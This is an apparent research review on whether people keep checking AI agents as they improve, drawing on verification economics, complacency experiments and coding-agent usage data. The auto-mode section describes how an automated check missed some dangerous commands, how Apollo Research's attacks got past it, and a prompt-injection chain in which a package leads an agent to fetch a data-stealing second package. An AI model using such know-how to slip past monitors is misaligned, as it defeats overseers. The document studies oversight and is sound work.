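Lijo tested how false beliefs about the error rate affected AI reviewers that checked figures in short briefs against company filings. The reviewers let no wrong figures through when they were told the true error rate. When they were told it was a tenth of the true rate, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5 per cent of briefs went out with a mistake. The reviewers were copies of one model that had explicit costs in its instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence about people.

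A firm has to check work to learn the error rate. By the same calculation that gave 3,000 correct payments in the earlier example, the firm with the purchasing agent would need about 90 error-free small orders, or about 900 error-free large ones, to be 95 per cent confident that it could stop checking orders of that size.

### Getting reviewers to keep looking

When an AI system improves, human checks may catch a smaller share of its errors and cost more as a result. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so verifying very accurate work can cost more than verifying mediocre work.

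Reviewers may also have less at stake than their employer. If missing a $10,000 error costs an employee $500 in lost bonuses, careful checking at a 1 per cent error rate saves the employee $3 an order but takes $20 worth of effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that rational workers can check too little for this reason, even without bias or misplaced trust. In the paper's model, a small change in a worker's or system's ability can also make the worker abruptly stop checking, so a firm might get little warning.

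Paying reviewers for accurate results gets more expensive as errors get rarer. Suppose the firm pays the reviewer a bonus for every correct order. At a 10 per cent error rate, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by six percentage points, so the bonus has to be about $333 to justify $20 of effort. At 1 per cent it has to be about $3,333, and the reviewer collects it on nearly every order. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment rule based only on observed accuracy, the cost grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

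The proposed solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If the firm plants an error in 5 per cent of orders and pays $667 for each one caught, a careful reviewer earns $20 an order on average, however reliable the agent is. This assumes that reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, and that money is what motivates them.

Without such a scheme, a firm might avoid the better system. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which firms may rationally delay adopting advanced AI, accept its occasional failures without human oversight, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The article recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

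### Automated checks and other people's losses

A firm can put an automated check before the human one. If the automated check removes 90 per cent of the errors in large orders, the error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the human check saves $6 instead of $60. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $10, so the firm should drop the $20 human check.

That conclusion depends on the automated check being as good as the firm thinks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI systems can share the blind spots of the AI systems they check, which creates false confidence. If the automated check removes only half the errors, a human check still saves $30, so the firm was wrong to drop it.

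A firm that bears only part of the loss will also check too little. Suppose the firm bears a quarter of each $10,000 loss and its customers bear the rest. The check costs $20 and prevents $60 of harm, but saves the firm only $15. The firm has a financial reason to keep the check only if it bears at least a third of the loss, so any liability rule that raises its share to that level can lead it to restore a worthwhile check. Liability can't make a poor check worthwhile, because the tired reviewer saves only $15 even when the firm bears the whole loss. It does give the firm a reason to find a better reviewer.

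Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy more unverified work because the cost of automating tasks is falling faster than the cost of verifying them. Cheaper AI doesn't by itself make a particular check less worthwhile, since the price of the agent's work doesn't appear in the inequality. But it can produce more work than qualified reviewers have time for, which would raise the cost of each check. A larger volume of work can also increase total harm. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI helps people send an agency three times as many applications. The agency's reviewers become twice as accurate, but it still approves 50 per cent more harmful applications.

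### When the reviewer makes the result worse

The model so far ignores Gwern's point that people can make a good system's results worse. If a reviewer wrongly changes a share *f* of correct orders, and each such mistake also costs *L*, the check pays only when:

*p* × *q* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L* > *r*

If the check spoils one correct order in 200, its saving on the better agent's large orders falls from $60 to about $10, which no longer covers the cost of the check.

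Experiments suggest that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations to make results from different tasks comparable. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

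How well the combination of people and AI performed depended heavily on which of them was better alone. The combination scored 0.46 above people alone when people were better, but 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better.

One of the experiments shows both patterns with an equally accurate AI system:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
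| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For the hotel reviews, involving people added four mistakes per hundred cases, so it would not have been worthwhile even if their time had cost nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to oversight. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, usually after seeing the AI's suggestion, and most tasks involved choosing from fixed options. A reviewer who runs tests on an agent's code has better ways to find errors than the people in these experiments had. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI.

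A newer study, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a similar pattern after using AI agents to gather 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, with an effect size of 0.35. The margins of error overlap with those of the earlier study, so this isn't good evidence that the gap has grown. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show that dividing the work was the cause.

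People can still improve an AI system's results when the two make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because their errors partly cancelled out. A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI system on average may therefore still improve its results, as long as the reviewer's opinion doesn't automatically override the system's.

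### Formal and real authority

A person can have the right to make the final decision and still have little control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). The paper is about human organisations, but its model also fits someone supervising an AI agent.

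In the model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate possible projects. The boss picks the best one if they learn enough to do so, and otherwise approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would be worse. The boss has formal authority either way, but an uninformed boss has handed real authority to the subordinate.

The boss's expected payoff is:

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − cost of investigating

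Here *E* and *e* are the probabilities that the boss and the subordinate become informed, and *B* is the value of the boss's preferred project. The boss expects the subordinate's favourite project to deliver a share *α* of that value. Investigating a little more is worth (1 − *αe*) × *B*, which is less when the subordinate is more likely to be informed or shares more of the boss's aims.

Suppose *B* is $100, *α* is 0.8 and investigating costs the boss $50 × *E*², where *E* is the boss's chance of being informed. The boss's best choice is then *E* = 1 − *αe*, where *e* is the subordinate's chance of being informed. If *e* rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the share of decisions the boss is informed about falls from 60 to 28 per cent. Real authority shifts to the subordinate, although the organisation chart stays the same. Overload and urgency also lead bosses to approve proposals without looking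 closely. Higher stakes have the opposite effect, because a larger *B* makes investigation more valuable.

Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement called contingent delegation. The subordinate can start a project without permission, and the boss evaluates it later and stops it if the loss would be large enough to justify intervening. For an AI agent, this would mean replacing approval with monitoring or review.

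One benefit of giving up formal authority is that subordinates may investigate more when nobody can overrule them. An AI agent presumably doesn't need that encouragement, but the person working with it might. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that gives a decision to either a person or an AI system. The AI's choices may match the organisation's aims more closely, but the person needs a reason to put effort into learning about the options. When the organisation wants that effort, it becomes more likely to give the person the decision and to invest less in making the AI reliable.

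Suppose an AI system chooses the right supplier 90 per cent of the time, and an attentive buyer with the final say raises that to 96 per cent. An upgrade brings the AI to 94 per cent, but the buyer stops investigating and accepts its choices. The company now gets the right supplier 94 per cent of the time, less often than with the old system. If another upgrade brings the AI to 98 per cent, the company no longer has this reason to hold it back, unless an attentive buyer could still improve on its choices.

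The evidence is mixed on how much less effort people make when AI helps them. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment in which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that accurate AI predictions reduced people's effort, but not enough to outweigh the benefit of seeing the predictions.

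### Why capability doesn't settle the direction

Leaving aside spoiled work, the case for a check depends on how much it saves for each dollar it costs:

(*p* × *q* × *L*) / *r*

A more capable system usually has a lower *p* on the same task. If nothing else changes, the ratio falls and the firm has less reason to check, as coupling predicts. But even if errors become ten times rarer, the ratio rises if *q* × *L* / *r* grows more than tenfold.

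That could happen without an extreme change in any one quantity. Suppose the original purchasing agent's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the firm moves it to orders where a mistake costs $5,000 instead of $1,000, and better software cuts the cost of a check from $20 to $5. Each dollar spent on checking now saves $6 instead of $3, so the firm has more reason to check the better agent than the original.

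Capability can affect each of the other quantities too. A better system might explain its work in a way that makes checking cheaper, or make subtler mistakes that are harder to catch. Its owner might give it more valuable work or keep it on the same work. So we can't tell whether people should check a system more or less just from knowing that it has improved. A forecaster who expects less checking also has to assume that the frequency of errors will fall faster than their cost rises, or that checks will get worse or cost more.

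## Whether people keep checking a system that is usually right

A firm deciding whether a check is worth its cost has to estimate what share of errors reviewers will catch, and that share can change later. Reviewers who have seen a system get thousands of jobs right may check the next one less carefully. Psychologists have run experiments on this problem since the early 1990s, at first with simulated aircraft controls and more recently with doctors and people using coding agents.

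### Steady automation and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people notice faults when a computer is watching for them. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers measured how many of those the participants noticed.

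For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions the routine missed than those with the changing one.

Participants seem to have stopped watching because they knew what to expect from the automation, not because it was good. This comparison was between steady and changeable automation, and some of the steady automation performed poorly, so people can stop watching a mediocre system too. A new AI model that makes fewer mistakes, but unfamiliar ones, might even keep its users alert for a while.

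When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was steady. So complacency depended on having other tasks. Most people who use AI agents do have other tasks, which is a large part of why they use agents. The sessions were also short, whereas Bainbridge warned about people who watch a quiet display for more than half an hour.

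In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Similarly, they found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias.

A missed failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent, however. A person doing three tasks at once has to divide their attention, and checking the most reliable one only occasionally may be the best policy. To demonstrate complacency, researchers have to show that people checked less often than the error rate warranted. Most of the experiments in this section measured only what people missed, so they are better evidence of how often people catch failures than of whether they were complacent.

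### When more automation fails

A second group of experiments varied how much of a task the automation did. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps people while the system works but leaves them worse off when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In one of their examples, a surgeon using more automated navigation software should operate faster and more accurately, but do worse if the software makes a mistake.

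A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that with more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and reported a lower workload. They were also less aware of what the system was doing, and performed worse when the automation stopped and they had to take over. Nine of the experiments tested such a takeover, and in five of them more automation made people worse at it.

The trade-off was sharpest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, which is the step from the second stage to the third in the four-stage model of automation. People who still make the choice themselves seem to stay better prepared to work without the automation. If so, a coding agent that finds a bug and suggests three fixes would leave its user better prepared to take over than one that picks a fix and applies it.

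The main weaknesses of the meta-analysis are that most of its experiments used students and that its method considered whether differences were statistically significant but not how large they were. The meta-analysis is also more about autonomy than capability, because the experiments varied what the automation did, not how often it was right.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among professionals. Licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, with different degrees of automation. The crews were more aware of the situation when more was automated, whereas the lumberjack effect would make them less aware. The researchers also found none of the expected effects on workload or on how well crews dealt with a failure.

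In a reply in the same issue of the journal, Wickens and colleagues objected that the failure scenario didn't test the lumberjack effect, because the automation hadn't failed. The automation was software that helped crews follow procedures, and it kept working when a valve in the plant didn't close. Better software might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve. A test of the effect would have required the software itself to give wrong instructions or stop working.

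Their other objections were about measurement. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real effect. The operators' own ratings of how far the automation had taken them out of the loop did fit the predicted pattern.

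The objection about the valve is the strongest, because the crews were supervising a plant with the software's help and weren't trying to catch the software's mistakes. The experiment is still useful evidence that skilled people can use automation without losing track of their work. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis included few studies of real operators, and that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies in real workplaces.

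### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment on checking an AI agent. In auto mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

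Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how the two overlapped, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

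Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, but would have caught about 16 if the two had made their mistakes independently. The commands that the automated check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout. The decline fits the idea that a run of harmless prompts teaches people to stop reading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find it hard to switch from quick, automatic judgements to careful analysis in the middle of a task, so a dangerous prompt might not break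 the habit.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people, not the same people before and after they got tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose when to show the command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start.

Fatigue can't explain most of the failure, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the command even early in a session. They may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts, lacked the knowledge to see the danger, or cared little about a test environment that wasn't theirs. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies.

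The artificial setting could bias the result in either direction. Programmers working on their own code have more to lose and might read more carefully than the testers did. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. With this many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6 per cent is only about two percentage points, so chance isn't a serious worry.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans, and it says that among its business customers, auto mode users submit about 25 per cent more code changes. It gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. It also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review.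 Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. He also notes that the automated check let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software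 package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second package, which then steals data. Each command would look like routine setup, unlike the clearly dangerous one that Anthropic's testers saw.

This form of approval worked very badly for the testers in the experiment, but the experiment can't show that approval gets worse as agents improve, because Anthropic didn't compare a more reliable agent with a less reliable one.

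### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Several experiments have measured what happens when an AI system gives a doctor the wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

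| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The second column of percentages is effectively the rate at which radiologists caught the system's mistakes, and even the most experienced caught fewer than half. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, though, because the first column includes the help that radiologists got from correct ones.

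The inexperienced radiologists got about 62 per cent of the 40 mammograms right. By a rough calculation, they would have got about 78 per cent right if only one suggestion had been wrong and they had responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment. So patients could benefit from a more accurate system even if radiologists caught no larger share of its errors. The experiment didn't test whether radiologists would catch an even smaller share when errors were that rare. The suggestions in it were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients.

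A smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that experience gave more protection against false alarms. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a healthy blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3 per cent when they saw the false alarm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable both times. It is uncertain that experts were unaffected, because each group made only 30 such readings.

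Doctors can also miss a problem because an AI system failed to flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening. But this kind of failure would be particularly hard to notice in practice, because there is no wrong suggestion on the screen for a reader to question.

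People also follow bad advice when they believe it comes from a human. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This makes it more likely that people who are unsure defer to any source they have reason to respect, and less likely that they are especially in awe of computers. They would have more reason to respect a more capable AI system.

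### Losing the skill to notice

Doctors who rely on AI for long enough may also get worse at working without it. That would weaken oversight, because a doctor who can no longer find a growth unaided is unlikely to notice one that the software has missed.

The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), also in Sánchez's review. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the video. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total, by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

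A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, for example, or the decline may have begun before the software arrived. Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still had access to the software for other patients, and may have become less attentive when they worked without it.

Since then, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, have reported a prospective trial in Norway that found no loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often each group found at least one polyp 5 millimetres or larger:

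| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Afterwards, neither group found significantly more or fewer than before, once the analysis allowed for differences between patients. So using the software doesn't seem to have made the doctors better or worse at finding polyps without it.

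The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian trial measured larger polyps of any type, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. Small growths are easier to overlook, so a decline in attention might lower the Polish count without affecting the Norwegian one. The software also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it, perhaps because they didn't depend on it much. If so, taking it away would have had little effect on them.

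Among experienced doctors, the Polish study estimated an odds ratio of 0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), where 1 means no change and a lower number means a decline. The Norwegian study estimated 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which is evidence against a decline as large as the Polish estimate, but not against a smaller one. The Norwegian evidence about beginners is weaker, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

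So far, there is only weak evidence that a few months of AI use makes doctors lose their skills. Neither study shows what happens over a whole career, or to doctors who train with the software from the beginning.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most promising remedy is to plant errors and tell people which ones they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues did this with users of a coding agent, who then fixed more hidden defects. A firm could measure how often its own staff catch errors by copying Anthropic's method, which changes only the text of an approval prompt, so that approving it does nothing dangerous. If staff catch about half the errors, the firm would need to plant about 100, or five for each of 20 people, to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points.

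Planting too many errors would defeat the purpose of the measurement. If real errors occur once in a thousand jobs and planted ones once in twenty, staff will be looking for errors that are much more common than real ones, so they may catch most of the planted errors and still miss the real ones. Planting only one error in a long session gives a more realistic figure but takes longer to produce a reliable estimate.

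Parasuraman and colleagues found that people kept noticing failures when the automation's reliability varied. Hospitals and airlines would not want to make their equipment less reliable every ten minutes to get this benefit. A firm might imitate the variation by planting many errors in some weeks and none in others, but this idea extrapolates from a flight simulation with 30-minute sessions.

Their other result suggests a simpler change, giving the person who monitors the system no other work. This worked well in the experiment but would be expensive, so a firm might reserve it for short periods of unusual risk, such as when an agent is changing a live database.

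Asking people to make fewer but more important decisions may also help. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests to run individual commands but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Users clearly don't approve plans automatically. However, this isn't a controlled comparison, and plans may give users more to object to. A rejection also doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught an error, since they may have changed their mind about what they want.

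Training has had disappointing results so far. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases with a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the other half. The course didn't fully protect them from the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with.

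An automated check can reduce the number of decisions that people face, as auto mode does, and it doesn't get tired, but it has blind spots. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built attacks to get past Anthropic's check, which missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and if the check keeps blocking an agent, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People then get the decisions that were difficult for the software. They may give a rare request more attention than the fiftieth in an hour, but the experiment with 1,053 testers didn't measure that.

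### How much a lower catch rate matters

How much better a system has to be to make up for worse checking depends on how good the checking was before. With an error rate of *p* and a catch rate of *q*, the share of jobs that go out with an error is:

*p* × (1 − *q*)

Complacency does the most harm where people had been checking well. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell from 17 per cent on early prompts to 5 per cent on late ones, so the share of errors that got through rose from 83 to 95 per cent. A system that made 13 per cent fewer errors would offset that rise. But if reviewers used to catch 90 per cent of errors and now catch 50 per cent, five times as many get through, and the system would have to make 80 per cent fewer errors to offset this.

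A firm could easily miss such a decline. It would record as many reviews as before and fewer corrections, and managers could take the fall in corrections as proof that the upgrade had worked. Oversight would then be less effective even though no one had decided to reduce it.

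## How users supervise coding agents

Companies' records of everyday use cover huge numbers of real sessions and show how long people leave an agent alone, how often they refuse its requests and how often they stop it. They can't show how many errors people missed. Experiments with planted errors can measure that, but they are usually short and artificial. Most of the companies' records concern coding agents, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

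### How long people leave an agent alone

In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

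The growth was smooth across model releases, which is evidence against an immediate response to greater capability but does not rule out a delayed one. Users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the software around the model may also have contributed.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found a jump in the length of the longest Claude Code turns, using records from customers of Jellyfish, a software analytics company. With the model Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted roughly 70 to 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish Research concludes that new models are increasing how long agents can run. But 90 minutes is within Opus 4.6's range, so the figures fit a burst of experimentation at least as well as a lasting increase.

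Turn length is also a crude measure of autonomy. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that only checked something every ten minutes. In 83 per cent of the longest turns, users were active for no more than 30 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent of ordinary turns. The length of the turns partly explains this difference, because a user would have to be active for about 28 minutes of a 94-minute turn to reach 30 per cent.

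*SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real coding sessions, offers some support for Anthropic's claim that there is a deployment overhang. Its 99.9th percentile turn lasted 55 minutes, when METR estimated that Claude Code could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours with a 50 per cent success rate. The corresponding figures in Anthropic's study were about 42 minutes and nearly five hours. METR's estimate had therefore more than doubled, while the 99.9th percentile turn was only about 30 per cent longer.

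The gap between 55-minute turns and 12-hour tasks is weaker evidence than it seems that agents could handle more autonomy than users give them. An agent may finish 12 hours of human work in under an hour, so a 55-minute turn could already use all of its ability. And if an agent fails at such tasks half the time, users who won't leave it alone with them may be giving it about as much autonomy as it can handle.

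If the overhang is real, it is evidence against the idea that capability determines autonomy. It is weaker evidence against the competition argument, because firms could take some time to adjust even if that argument is right. A defender would expect the gap to close within a few years, and the data covers only a few months.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

Claude Code users can switch on full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without asking permission. In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with about ten sessions.

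Anthropic infers from these figures that experienced users shift from approval to monitoring. The figures are better evidence that oversight has changed form than that it has disappeared.

However, users don't always interrupt to correct the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent, and in 17 per cent they stopped the agent because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. In others, they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3 per cent of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns go wrong, which Anthropic didn't measure.

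*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57 per cent said that they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reason for intervening, selected by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34 per cent selected the reason that the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. So developers seem to interrupt agents mostly to keep them on task, and less often as a safety check.

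Users make most corrections after the agent has stopped. In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of turns, a rate that stayed stable, but they pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, typically by asking for changes. Counting only approvals and interruptions would miss nearly all of this pushback.

Users who push back often can still miss important errors. A page that leaks passwords, for example, is much harder to notice than a misplaced button. Users pushed back at about the same rate in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent writes all the code, as in sessions where they wrote some of it themselves. Yet vibe-coded work introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative work and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. The comparison supports the view that active overseers can miss a lot, though the projects may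 have differed in other ways.

### Less human involvement in harder tasks

Anthropic also sells access to its models through an API, which other companies use to build their own agents. It sampled nearly a million tool calls made through the API, which are individual actions such as running code or sending a message. On the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, 87 per cent of tool calls showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

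Anthropic suggests two reasons why users may supervise agents less on complex tasks. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Because better models can take on harder tasks, greater capability can indirectly lead to less oversight, even if users don't relax their supervision because the model has improved.

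If 80 per cent of an agent's actions were on simple tasks and 20 per cent on complex ones, people would be involved in 83 per cent of actions at Anthropic's rates. If a better model attracted more difficult work and the split became even, the figure would fall to 77 per cent, even though people supervised each kind of task as much as before. The lower rate of involvement in complex tasks is the February study's strongest support for the idea that oversight falls as capability rises.

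The percentages are uncertain. Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved, and Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, as can happen when an agent is moderating a message that somebody wrote. The true figures are therefore probably lower, and if Claude made this mistake more often on simple tasks, the gap is smaller too. But a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see them. Claude classified only 0.8 per cent of the actions as irreversible, so later review could still correct most mistakes.

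In Claude Code, unlike on the API, people were involved more often in harder tasks. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and did so more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of these stops. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a request is ambiguous, so this part of oversight depends on a developer's choice. These questions can't replace a person's own checks, because an agent won't ask about a mistake if it is confident that it is right.

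### Who makes the decisions

An agent that runs for an hour might be making every important choice itself or following a detailed plan that its user wrote. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to distinguish these cases. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It classified the decisions as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

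On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. A single scale of autonomy would not show this difference, which resembles the four-stage model's separation of deciding from acting. The difference supports the design view, since users kept most of the control over what the agent was meant to achieve and gave up most of the control over how it worked.

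Claude did more work per prompt when users left more of the decisions to it. It took about ten actions per prompt on average, but about eight when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

The number of actions an agent took per prompt also depended on the user's knowledge. Sessions by people whom the model rated as novices at the task produced about five actions per prompt, compared with 12 for experts. The difference shrank but remained when Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and value, in the same month, with the same family of models. So two people with similar models can give them quite different amounts of autonomy. The experts weren't obviously being careless, since their sessions reached a verified success, such as passing tests, about twice as often as those of novices. But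 the model gave higher ratings for precise instructions and requests for verification, so part of the link between expertise and success may come from how it defined expertise.

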